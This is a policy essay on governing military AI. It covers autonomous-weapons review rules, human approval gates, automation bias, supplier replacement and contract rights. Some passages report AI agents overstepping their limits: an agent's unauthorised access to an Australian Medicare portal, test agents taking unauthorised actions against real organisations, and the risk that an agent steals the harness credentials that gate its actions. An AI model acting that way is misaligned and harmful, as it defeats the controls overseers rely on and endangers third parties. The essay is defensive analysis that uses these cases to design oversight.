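The most detailed public rules on changes to autonomous weapons are American. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A modified weapon needs a new review if any of five things differs so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval:

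- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments where it will operate
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that the enemy is likely to use

Under the last item, a change in enemy tactics can trigger a new review even if nobody has changed the model. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so officials have to decide whether a change such as a new type of camouflage net qualifies.

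Changes that don't need a senior review still need testing. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, testers must check that further changes have not degraded its critical safety features. The Department of Defense also requires officials to verify that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour before it enters use, if the weapon needs senior approval.

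In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate testing rules. Congress has since passed a law on notification of these waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

Even if the medium-sized state's drone model were American, these rules would not cover it, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. They would not normally cover the staff model either, because it is not a weapon system. The directive's testing rules would apply if the same recognition model pointed out targets to the operator of an armed drone. If the armed drone could select and attack targets by itself, it would usually need the senior review as well.

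CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. A new version may since have replaced the 2023 text. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Under that definition, retraining a model in a command system could also trigger a review. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would write some of the testing rules into law and require the department to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

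Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) applies its rulebook, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), to all defence projects that include AI, so both of the state's models would fall under it. Its chapter on the life of an AI system covers modification as well as verification. The MOD admits that the rulebook is in many ways an "ideal end state", and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that a related handbook from the Defence AI Centre treats the risks and obligations of AI as changing throughout a system's life. On that approach, an approval given at purchase can't be final.

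Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, also requires a legal review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not define "new" or mention software. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross includes weapons that a state modifies after they have passed review. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the military acquires or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

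Retraining an unarmed drone's model to recognise a new net probably doesn't create a new weapon. That would be much harder to argue if software passed the model's marks straight to a munition. The lawyers would then need the error rates for ambulances and civilian lorries, because the law prohibits weapons that their users can't direct at a specific military target.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

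Medical regulators face a similar conflict between speed and scrutiny. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, their benefits and risks, and how it will test each one. It can then release updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application. A change outside the plan may need one.

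Directive 3000.09 leaves room for something similar, because a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it falls outside the scope of the earlier one. For the drone model, the auditors could approve a range like this:

| Release under the existing approval | Get a new approval |
|---|---|
| New camouflage on vehicle types the model already recognises | A new type of vehicle |
| Daylight video in the two approved regions | Thermal video or another region |
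| Fine-tuning of the audited version | A new model from the supplier |
| No more errors on protected vehicles | Any increase in those errors |
| Marks that go to an operator | Marks that go directly to a weapon |

Testers should compare every update with the last fully audited version, because small changes can add up. If each update reduced accuracy on civilian lorries by half a percentage point compared with the one before, 20 updates would reduce it by 10 points. Approval should also expire, for example after six months or ten updates.

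The medical comparison has limits. Tumours do not change their appearance to deceive a particular scanner, and hospitals often learn the true diagnosis later, whereas an army may never find out whether the vehicle it destroyed was a military truck. An army therefore needs a narrower range and an earlier end date than a hospital would.

Advance approval suits the drone model much better than the staff model. Engineers can describe a new camouflage net and test most of its likely effects. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that a narrow change in a language model's training data can alter its behaviour on unrelated subjects, so a description of the change is a poor guide to its effects. The state could let brigades add documents to the staff model's reference library under a standing approval, but send every fine-tuned version back to the auditors.

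## Human authority over weapons, networks and training data

A drone model that has passed every test will still sometimes label a farmer's lorry as a military truck. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what is done with that label. The state can limit the harm by setting up gates, points where nothing goes further until a named person approves it.

### Three gates

The weapons gate stands between a model's output and a weapon. The medium-sized state's reconnaissance drones are unarmed, but an artillery battery can fire at a position they report, so their model needs this gate too. The network gate stands between an output and any change to a computer network, such as blocking an address, closing an account or deleting a file. The training gate stands between the results of an operation and the next training set.

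The training gate gets the least attention. Wei and Shu say that a model's output must not directly trigger "kinetic, coercive, or strategically consequential action", and retraining is none of these. But suppose the battery destroys 100 vehicles that the model marked as military trucks, and ten were civilian lorries. Burnt wrecks look alike, so a hurried labeller may record all 100 as military because the army attacked them. The next version of the model then learns from ten mislabelled lorries and becomes more likely to mark other civilian lorries as military.

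The person at this gate should therefore come from outside the unit that ordered the strikes. Labellers need to be able to answer "unknown". If investigators are looking into a strike, the army should preserve the footage but keep it out of training until they finish.

### Restricted authority

Authority at a gate is restricted if only a few roles hold it, each role has written powers, and the system records every decision. Neither the supplier nor a model may approve anything. The medium-sized state might divide the powers like this:

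| Gate | Who approves | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Brigade fire-support officer | One position and one type of ammunition, for three minutes |
| Network | Duty network officer, plus an operations officer if the machine supports a current operation | One exact command, for ten minutes |
| Training data | Head of labelling at the national data centre | One batch of footage, for one model |

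Each role also needs a deputy for nights and casualties, or people will start sharing passwords.

A written rule that a person must approve each fire order is weak protection if the software can bypass it. Digital signatures are stronger. With them, a weapons battery's computer accepts a fire order only if someone has signed it with a key stored on an approver's card, and the model has no card. The supplier's engineers may still maintain the program that checks signatures, so the army has to control the list of valid keys to stop an engineer from adding one.

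The ban on approval by a model also applies when a second model checks the first. If both were trained on similar pictures, they may well make the same mistake about a lorry.

Besides the usual log of the model's inputs and outputs, the system should record what each reviewer saw, how long they viewed it, and what they decided.

### From a mark to an artillery strike

Wei and Shu propose four properties that would build human authority into military AI systems. Contestability lets authorised people reject an output without disrupting the work, and traceability lets them see which model, version, data and rules produced it. Escalation automatically sends unclear or serious cases to a higher level. Non-self-execution means that no output takes effect on its own.

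A drone films a vehicle under a net, 12 kilometres from the artillery battery, and the model returns "military truck, 91%". The message contains a label, a position, a time and a version number, but no firing order, so it can't trigger an attack by itself.

State-controlled software then checks the message. It rejects any position that is outside the area where the brigade may fire or too close to a hospital. It also rejects old marks. A mark disappears after three minutes unless the drone sees the vehicle again, because a truck driving at 40 kilometres per hour covers two kilometres in that time.

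An analyst watches the raw video and records what it shows before the screen displays the model's label, confidence score and version. If the analyst recorded a civilian lorry, the recommendation goes no further. The software shouldn't require a longer explanation for a refusal than for an approval, because a tired analyst will take the easier option. If the analyst is unsure, or civilians are nearby, the case automatically goes to the brigade commander and a legal adviser.

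If nothing prevents the strike, the fire-support officer approves it. Anyone in the chain can halt it until the gun fires. After that, the shell is in the air for about half a minute and nobody can recall it.

If the link to the battery fails, no valid approval arrives, so the battery doesn't fire. The US directive on autonomous weapons has a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If they lose communications, they may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already chosen. An enemy can exploit such a rule by jamming the link, so the brigade may want to give an officer near the battery the same powers in advance.

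### Cutting off a server

The state might also use an agent to guard its headquarters network. At three in the morning, the agent detects a brigade's supply server copying files to a computer that the server has never contacted. It proposes to isolate the server.

The agent doesn't have the passwords needed to disconnect the server. The harness has them, and the agent can only submit the exact command it wants to run. The harness looks up what depends on the server and finds that the brigade orders ammunition through it, so an operations officer has to approve as well. Both officers should read the command, because the agent's summary might mention one server when the command would disconnect 40.

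They may refuse, for example because the unfamiliar computer is a backup machine that engineers installed the day before. If they approve, the harness runs only that command.

Deciding what to do when nobody answers is harder here than with artillery, because an intruder keeps copying files during the wait. The commander can authorise a smaller step in advance. If nobody answers within five minutes, the harness blocks traffic to the unfamiliar computer but leaves the server available to the brigade. It removes the block after an hour unless an officer extends it.

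Stopping an agent halfway can leave a network worse off than before, with only some settings changed. Engineers therefore need a script, tested beforehand, that restores the old settings. If the brigade loses contact with the approving officers, the harness allows the agent only the smaller step, and a local administrator does anything further by hand.

### Forty-five seconds

These procedures are worth little if the reviewers don't have time to follow them. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported that a US operator could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. One person working at that speed has

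3,600 seconds ÷ 80 = 45 seconds

for each target, down from two minutes.

That may be enough for a tank in an open field. It isn't enough to watch the video, compare it with a map, look for civilians and consider what else the vehicle could be. If a proper review takes four minutes on average, 80 recommendations an hour need

80 × 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 5.3

and therefore at least six reviewers, without breaks. A brigade that has only one should limit the system to 15 recommendations an hour.

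The approval rate is a poor test of whether reviewers are exercising judgment. If the model is right 95% of the time and a reviewer approves 95% of its recommendations, the reviewer may have caught every error or may have rejected recommendations at random. The army can find out by mixing in false recommendations made from old footage, which the software blocks whatever the reviewer decides. If a reviewer catches 60% of these and the same share of real errors, then in an hour with 80 real recommendations, eight of them wrong, about three wrong ones (8 × 0.4) still get through.

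### What experiments show about reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. Both groups had working instruments that showed what was happening.

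*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a decision closer to approving the use of a weapon. More than 500 people looked briefly at aerial images and decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

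The participants had already given their own answer before they heard the robot's, so showing analysts the raw video first doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the artillery procedure, the software should lock the analyst's first answer. If the model gives a different answer about a vehicle, a second person can look at it, but the analyst shouldn't be able to switch quietly to the model's answer.

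In the largest study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people with more knowledge. A one-day introduction to AI could therefore make officers worse at reviewing its advice.

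None of these participants had an officer's training or faced real consequences. Training might make soldiers more careful, while fatigue and fear could make them less so. Published studies can't settle the question, so an army should test its own reviewers with planted errors.

### Hurried review in recent wars

The best-known report of hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024, *+972* and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. Intelligence officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It said its databases are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each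 target meets the definitions in international law and its own orders.

These accounts conflict, and the officers were anonymous. The military's reply describes what analysts must do, but not how long they spent doing it. Records of how long each target was on screen would settle most of the dispute, but the military hasn't published any. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a US legal institute that also campaigns, states that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. It also warns that people who are supposed to verify targets independently may become too deferential to the software.

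The South China Morning Post reported that the US military used AI more extensively against Iran in 2026 than in any earlier war, and that Maven recommended potential operations. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. That would be true whether a person spent two minutes reviewing each target or ten seconds. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon has sharply reduced its efforts to assess the risk of civilian harm.

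### Why network changes need the same care

A change to a computer network can cut off a hospital or affect another country within seconds, even though it seems mild compared with an artillery strike. In recent incidents, AI agents have also taken actions nobody asked them to take.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that, according to the Australian government, the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records. The agent accessed the portal on 18 June, and OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Information Age's *Inside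 OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays within the government.

If the agent had belonged to a foreign army, Australia would have had to work out whether it was under attack. American and Chinese security experts who advise on official talks warn that a military cyber operation launched by an AI system could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. But a government can use the channel only if it knows what its own agent has done, and in the Australian case the victim waited 12 weeks for that information.

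Agents have also become much better at breaking into networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, so its true success rate under those conditions is very probably at least 78%, since a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 5%). Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

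The test conditions favoured the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The result doesn't show that a member of the public could break into a real company with the ordinary version. It is more relevant to armed forces, which may want models without such safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

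The result also exposes a weakness in the network gate, because the gate is a program on a computer. An agent that can compromise a well-defended network might be able to obtain the passwords that its harness withholds. The army should therefore run the approval software on a separate machine that the agent can't log in to, and keep the signing keys on physical cards.

An agent doesn't need a hostile order to attempt something like this. In the institute's own cyber tests, mentioned earlier, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8%). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into public open-source software. The tests were permissive, so the 8% rate isn't an estimate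 for ordinary office work. In September the AI Security Institute found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### What governments require

American and British policy both demand human involvement in the use of force, but neither requires a person to approve every attack.

| | US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | British policy | US–China understanding, November 2026 |
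|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons | Humans "involved" in military decisions |
| Cyber operations | Excludes them | The rulebook covers all defence AI | Unclear |
| Form | Binding within the department | Published policy and an internal rulebook | Spoken account by a US official |

The US directive leaves commanders to judge what is appropriate. It excludes cyber capabilities, so the main American rules on autonomy in weapons do not cover an agent able to disable an enemy's network. Other US rules and legal reviews still apply to cyber operations.

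In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without suitable human involvement, but says that real-time supervision can sometimes be an unnecessary constraint. The ministry's rulebook isn't limited to weapons, so it is a better starting point for the medium-sized state than the US directive, although the state would still have to specify who approves what.

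Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned against regulation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced an agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a system to carry out a small attack by itself, and Bessent didn't define "major".

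Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work, and Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. An earlier understanding covered only nuclear weapons but was firmer, because the White House put it in writing. After Xi met President Joe Biden in 2024, the White House stated that both leaders wanted humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Nobody outside either government can check compliance with either understanding.

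### Missile defence

Sometimes a person can't approve each shot. A supersonic missile flying just above the waves might first appear on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away. At 800 metres per second it arrives in

25,000 ÷ 800 ≈ 31 seconds

and the ship needs part of that time to launch an interceptor and let it fly. A reviewer who took 45 seconds would still be deciding when the missile hit. Navies have used automatic guns against such attacks for decades. The US directive exempts weapons that defend crewed ships and bases from its senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack objects rather than people.

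This argument is strong, but the Patriot air-defence system's record in Iraq shows the danger. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew. In April another battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that there had been about 4,000 friendly aircraft flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms for every enemy missile.

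Advance authorisation doesn't have to remove the weapons gate. A commander can still decide when to switch automatic fire on, in which area, against what kind of target and for how long, and an operator can switch it off. Authorising fire in advance is reasonable where few harmless objects look or move like the target and where waiting would mean being hit. Neither condition holds for the medium-sized state's drone model, because civilian lorries look a lot like military trucks and a parked truck will usually still be there after a four-minute wait.

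### Power in a few hands

The four requirements all move control from the supplier to the state. But a supplier's limits can restrain officials who would misuse a model. Anthropic's refusal to permit mass surveillance of Americans, for example, might have done this. If the state owns the weights and can train the refusals out, those limits no longer restrain its officials.

AI also reduces the number of people whose cooperation such officials need. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco reported that a US Army corps using Maven needed only about 20 people to match a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. This is far more efficient, but it also leaves far fewer people in a position to refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders who seized power have always needed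 the cooperation of many others, and that sufficiently capable AI could replace those people.

The argument against relying on a company to protect a country's constitution is that voters didn't choose the company, which may be foreign and can drop its model's limits for the next contract. This is a good reason for the state to take over those limits, but not to abolish them. The state could keep the model's refusals of clearly unlawful tasks, such as helping to arrest members of parliament, and require an outside body's consent before anyone trains them out. It could also divide the approval keys so that no single minister or general controls every approval.

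Someone outside the chain of command has to check that these limits still exist. Courts can decide whether surveillance had a warrant and order the army to produce the relevant logs, but they usually act only after the harm, and only if somebody knows enough to sue. A legislature can act earlier by refusing money. To do that, it needs lists of every system connected to a weapon or able to change a network and of every advance authorisation in force, along with the number of recommendations per reviewer and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. The US Congress often lacks basic information of this kind, according to Toh and Ayoub. Even the military's inventories of its AI systems are secret.

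Inspectors with security clearances can examine what a parliament can't debate in public. They should be able to arrive unannounced, confirm that the running model's hash matches that of the approved version, and replay a random sample of decisions. They can also compare the system's records with others that its administrators don't control. If a battery fired 300 shells in a month and the log contains approvals for only 280, the inspectors can ask who authorised the other 20.

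## Keeping the supplier replaceable: software and contracts

The gates, logs and passwords that limit a model's authority are part of the harness. If the state owns the harness, it can keep its rules in force when it changes the model. Its ability to change the model depends on how engineers build the harness and on rights it must negotiate before signing a contract.

### Six layers around the model

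Wei and Shu suggest testing any military AI system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. They propose a six-layer design in which suppliers' models occupy only one layer. The table follows a request from an officer at one of the medium-sized state's brigade headquarters for a summary of 30 reports about a river crossing.

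| Layer | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Input and provenance | The request and the 30 reports | The reports, labelled with their source, reliability and uncertainty |
| Analytical model | The labelled reports | A structured summary, which can't act as a command |
| Sovereign orchestration | The summary | The summary in a standard format, or the task again, to a second model or a person |
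| Constraint and review | The standard summary | A summary that meets the state's rules, to a human reviewer |
| Authorisation | The reviewed recommendation, such as a new supply route | An order, if an authorised officer approves |
| Audit and rollback | Records from all the other layers | Logs for investigators, and the means to restore an earlier version |

Orchestration comes third in the list, but it also has to act before the model does, because it decides which model gets the task.

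The standard format makes models exchangeable. One model might describe a crossing as "likely", while another gives a probability and a list of sources. Orchestration puts both answers into the same fields, so the command software that receives them can work with either model. Allies could also share the format and the logging rules while using different models.

Using a shared format has a drawback, because it works best for tasks that every model can do. If only one model can read maps, the army must either do without map reading or accept losing it when it switches to another model.

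All this is conceptual. Wei and Shu report no experiment and leave it to future research to measure how well a system copes with a change of model. Their paper also promotes a particular design, the Energetic Paradigm, and lists an institute of that name as an affiliation. The design is sensible, but they haven't shown that a headquarters using it would recover faster than one using another design.

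### When a supplier fails

Suppose the state runs a large closed staff model on servers in the capital. It also keeps the smaller open-weight model, which comes from a developer in another country. One day, engineers restart the servers and the large model doesn't start, because its licence has expired and the supplier's government has forbidden a renewal.

The harness is the first to detect that a model has stopped. Once a minute it sends the model a question with a known answer, and after three failures it alerts the duty engineer. A model that has become more restrictive is harder to detect, so the harness should also run a fixed set of, say, 300 past requests after every update. If refusals rise from 3 to 18, engineers can restore the previous version before officers depend on the new one.

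The harness then sends requests to the smaller model, which loads within minutes. This works only if auditors have already approved that model and engineers have kept its instructions up to date. Otherwise the army must either use an untested model or go without one.

The chips that ran the large model are now free, so they can run several copies of the smaller one, and speed isn't a problem. But suppose the auditors approved the smaller model for summaries and not for drafting orders. If the brigades send 120 requests an hour and 30 of them are for draft orders, officers have to write those 30 by hand. At 40 minutes each, that takes

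30 × 40 ÷ 60 = 20 officers

working without a break. If the brigades can spare only eight, they can write 12 orders an hour, so commanders need to have decided in advance which orders come first.

A manual procedure also needs people who still know how to follow it. An army that had used AI to shrink a targeting staff from 2,000 to 20, the ratio Probasco reported for one US corps, could not return to the old method at short notice. The medium-sized state should practise working without the model every few months.

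Over the next few days, engineers adapt the smaller model's instructions for drafting orders. Testers compare its drafts with past orders, and the auditors decide whether to approve it for wider use.

If the foreign government lifts its ban three weeks later, the army shouldn't switch straight back. Testers first compare the large model's hash with that of the approved version. If they match and the approval is still valid, a short acceptance test is enough. If the supplier has sent a new version, it needs the same examination as any other new model. One brigade can then use the model for a few days before the others do.

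The drone model has a simpler fallback, because operators can watch the raw video. The army's 20 drones record 40 hours a day, so if one person can watch attentively for four hours a day, the work takes ten people. Installing another company's model would be harder, because it has to run on the drone's processor and accept the camera's video format. The state should therefore buy the technical specifications for both along with the drone.

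A second supplier is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the first. Two American companies are subject to the same export rules, and two products with different names may contain the same underlying model. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* recommends that, when they win the contract and after every major change, suppliers disclose the models and components inside their products and the countries where the computing takes place.

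### What does not transfer

A harness can send a request to a new model in seconds, but much of the work that made the old model useful does not transfer to the new one.

Prompts are the standing instructions that tell a model how to do a task. Engineers adjust them over months to correct one model's recurring errors, such as leaving out grid references, so they may work poorly with a different model. Adapters don't transfer to a different model at all. An army can train a new adapter from the examples used to train the old one, but it has to start again if it saved only the finished file.

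Tool settings need checking too when the model is replaced. Suppose the harness forwards to officers every vehicle that the drone model marks with at least 90% confidence. If the new model is overconfident, the same setting will send them far more false marks. Test results also apply only to the model version tested, so the new model starts with none.

Staff habits are the least visible loss. Officers learn where the old model tends to go wrong and check those places, but the new model will make different mistakes. Wei and Shu describe a related danger, "normative drift through convenience", in which an organisation gradually adapts its expectations to what its main supplier's model can and can't do. For example, planners might stop asking for a type of analysis that the model always refuses, and nobody would think to ask a new model for it.

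By a rough estimate, training users takes more than twice as long as revising prompts and auditing combined. If the staff model has 40 prompts that take four hours each to revise, that is 160 hours. An audit like the one in Taylor and colleagues' experiment takes 240 hours. Training 500 users for two hours each takes 1,000 hours.

### The Pentagon's 180 days

The US order to remove Anthropic's products, which followed the dispute over the company's usage policy, is the best public evidence of how hard it is to replace a military AI supplier. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the department's chief information officer signed the memo on 6 March 2026. The memo allowed 180 days for the removal, until 2 September. According to Firstpost, officials were to start with critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons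 and missile defence, and could seek exemptions from the deadline.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran.

The bureaucracy was also slow. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second, almost identical memo, dated 2 April, which restarted the 180-day period and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force took another seven weeks to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. On 9 July its research laboratory formally told contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

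Finding the AI models inside a product can be difficult. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought from one company sends queries to another company's model. An army that keeps a list of the models inside each product could skip much of this search.

On 10 September Emil Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The removal therefore took about seven months from the first memo.

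It's less clear how well the replacements work. Michael didn't say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or requests, and as the department's negotiator he had a reason to present the change as a success. He told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he gave no measurements.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, where users could not build agents or connect the models to their email. If this one official's estimate and explanation are right, the software around the model affected their work more than the choice of model did.

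Seven months is a long time given the Pentagon's advantages. Several American companies were willing to replace Anthropic, and Claude kept running during the work. A medium-sized state that lost a foreign model overnight would have neither advantage. But the Pentagon hadn't prepared for a switch, and Michael called relying on one model a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. A state with a second model already approved should be able to restore basic service in hours, although rebuilding everything around the model could still take months.

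### Britain's Sovereign Harness

Britain has started to pay for a design that keeps the supplier replaceable. On 2 December 2026 the Cabinet Office announced a £3.1 million contract for Arondite's Sovereign Harness, one of the first two awards from a £180 million programme to buy research and development from British AI companies. The project will add two functions to Cobalt, a platform that Arondite already supplies to the Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force.

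The project aims to make models exchangeable but has no results yet. Once the software exists, the ministry could test it by withdrawing a model without warning during an exercise and measuring how long staff take to return to an agreed standard of work. Watching engineers connect a second model would prove much less, because connecting a model is easier than getting staff back to that standard.

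Success would also make the harness harder to replace. The programme lets companies keep the intellectual property they create, and Arondite is a young company with 80 employees. The Royal Navy had already agreed a separate multi-million-pound deal in November to use Arondite's software across the Commando Force, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026). If a larger foreign company bought Arondite, the forces could swap models freely and still depend on a foreign supplier for the software that controls them. The ministry therefore needs rights to the harness's source code at least as much as it needs rights to any model.

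### Rights to put in the contract

CSIS explains that Britain's standard defence contract terms were written for patents, designs and technical documents, not for model weights, training data or evaluation data. The Ministry of Defence's AI rulebook, JSP 936, calls for the freedom to "maintain, modify, upgrade and operate" AI systems, but without suitable contract terms the ministry would need the supplier's cooperation to do so.

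American forces have had similar trouble with aircraft. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 US Government Accountability Office report that found a lack of rights to technical data had limited the services' plans for maintaining aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22. The Pentagon usually buys rights that cover operation, maintenance, installation and training, but not upgrades, which for an AI model would include retraining.

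The medium-sized state would need eight rights to keep its models replaceable.

| Right | What it allows | What a buyer may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent use of a fixed version | Running a tested model after the contract ends | Licence files and certificates that still expire |
| A copy of the weights, or escrow | Recovery if the supplier fails or refuses access | The keys and software needed to run them |
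| Permission to fine-tune | Correcting drift without the supplier | Contractors and allies who may do the work |
| Ownership of adapters and data | Training the next model on the same examples | Logs and corrections stored by the supplier |
| Audit access | Independent tests before use | Access to later versions as well |
| Notice of changes | Time to test a change or refuse it | Changes to filters and terms of use |
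| Support in war | Repairs and updates during fighting | Export bans by the supplier's government |
| Exit help | Moving to another supplier | A price fixed before the relationship goes wrong |

These rights depend on one another. The state can own an adapter and still be unable to use it if its right to run the base model ends.

In an escrow arrangement, the supplier would deposit the weights, configuration files and training data with a neutral third party, which would release them to the state only on agreed conditions, for example if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing access. The supplier has to deposit every new version, or the state may recover a model that is two years old. Once a year, engineers should rebuild the model from the deposit on an isolated machine and check that it gives the same answers. The third party should be outside the supplier's home country, whose government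 could otherwise block the release. The supplier may need an export licence to deposit the files there.

CSIS also recommends naming a successor to the supplier in advance and securing step-in rights, which let the customer take over a service if the supplier can't run it. These measures help only if the successor has trained people and enough hardware.

Support in war is the hardest right to secure. Many US defence contracts require a supplier to keep working while the two sides settle a dispute, which commercial contracts rarely do. Trope thinks such a clause probably applied to Google when more than 3,000 of its employees asked it to cancel its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme to identify objects in drone footage. Google finished the contract but didn't seek another. Such a clause can oblige a supplier to finish the work it promised, but it can't make the supplier deliver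 the next model or override a foreign government's ban. The medium-sized state should therefore get the manuals, training tools and spare licence files before a war starts.

### What "any lawful use" leaves out

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon focused on permission "to use technology for all lawful purposes", in the words of a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Such a clause stops the supplier from forbidding lawful uses by contract, so the supplier can't object if a brigade uses the staff model to plan a lawful artillery strike. But the clause doesn't let an auditor examine the weights or an engineer change them. If the supplier trained the model to refuse questions about artillery, the model will still refuse them even though the contract permits the use. The clause also doesn't oblige the supplier to renew the contract or deliver another version.

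If the buyer is foreign, the clause may also not specify whose law applies. When an operation is legal under the buyer's law but breaches sanctions in the supplier's country, both sides can claim to be right. The contract should name the law that applies and the person who decides whether a use is lawful.

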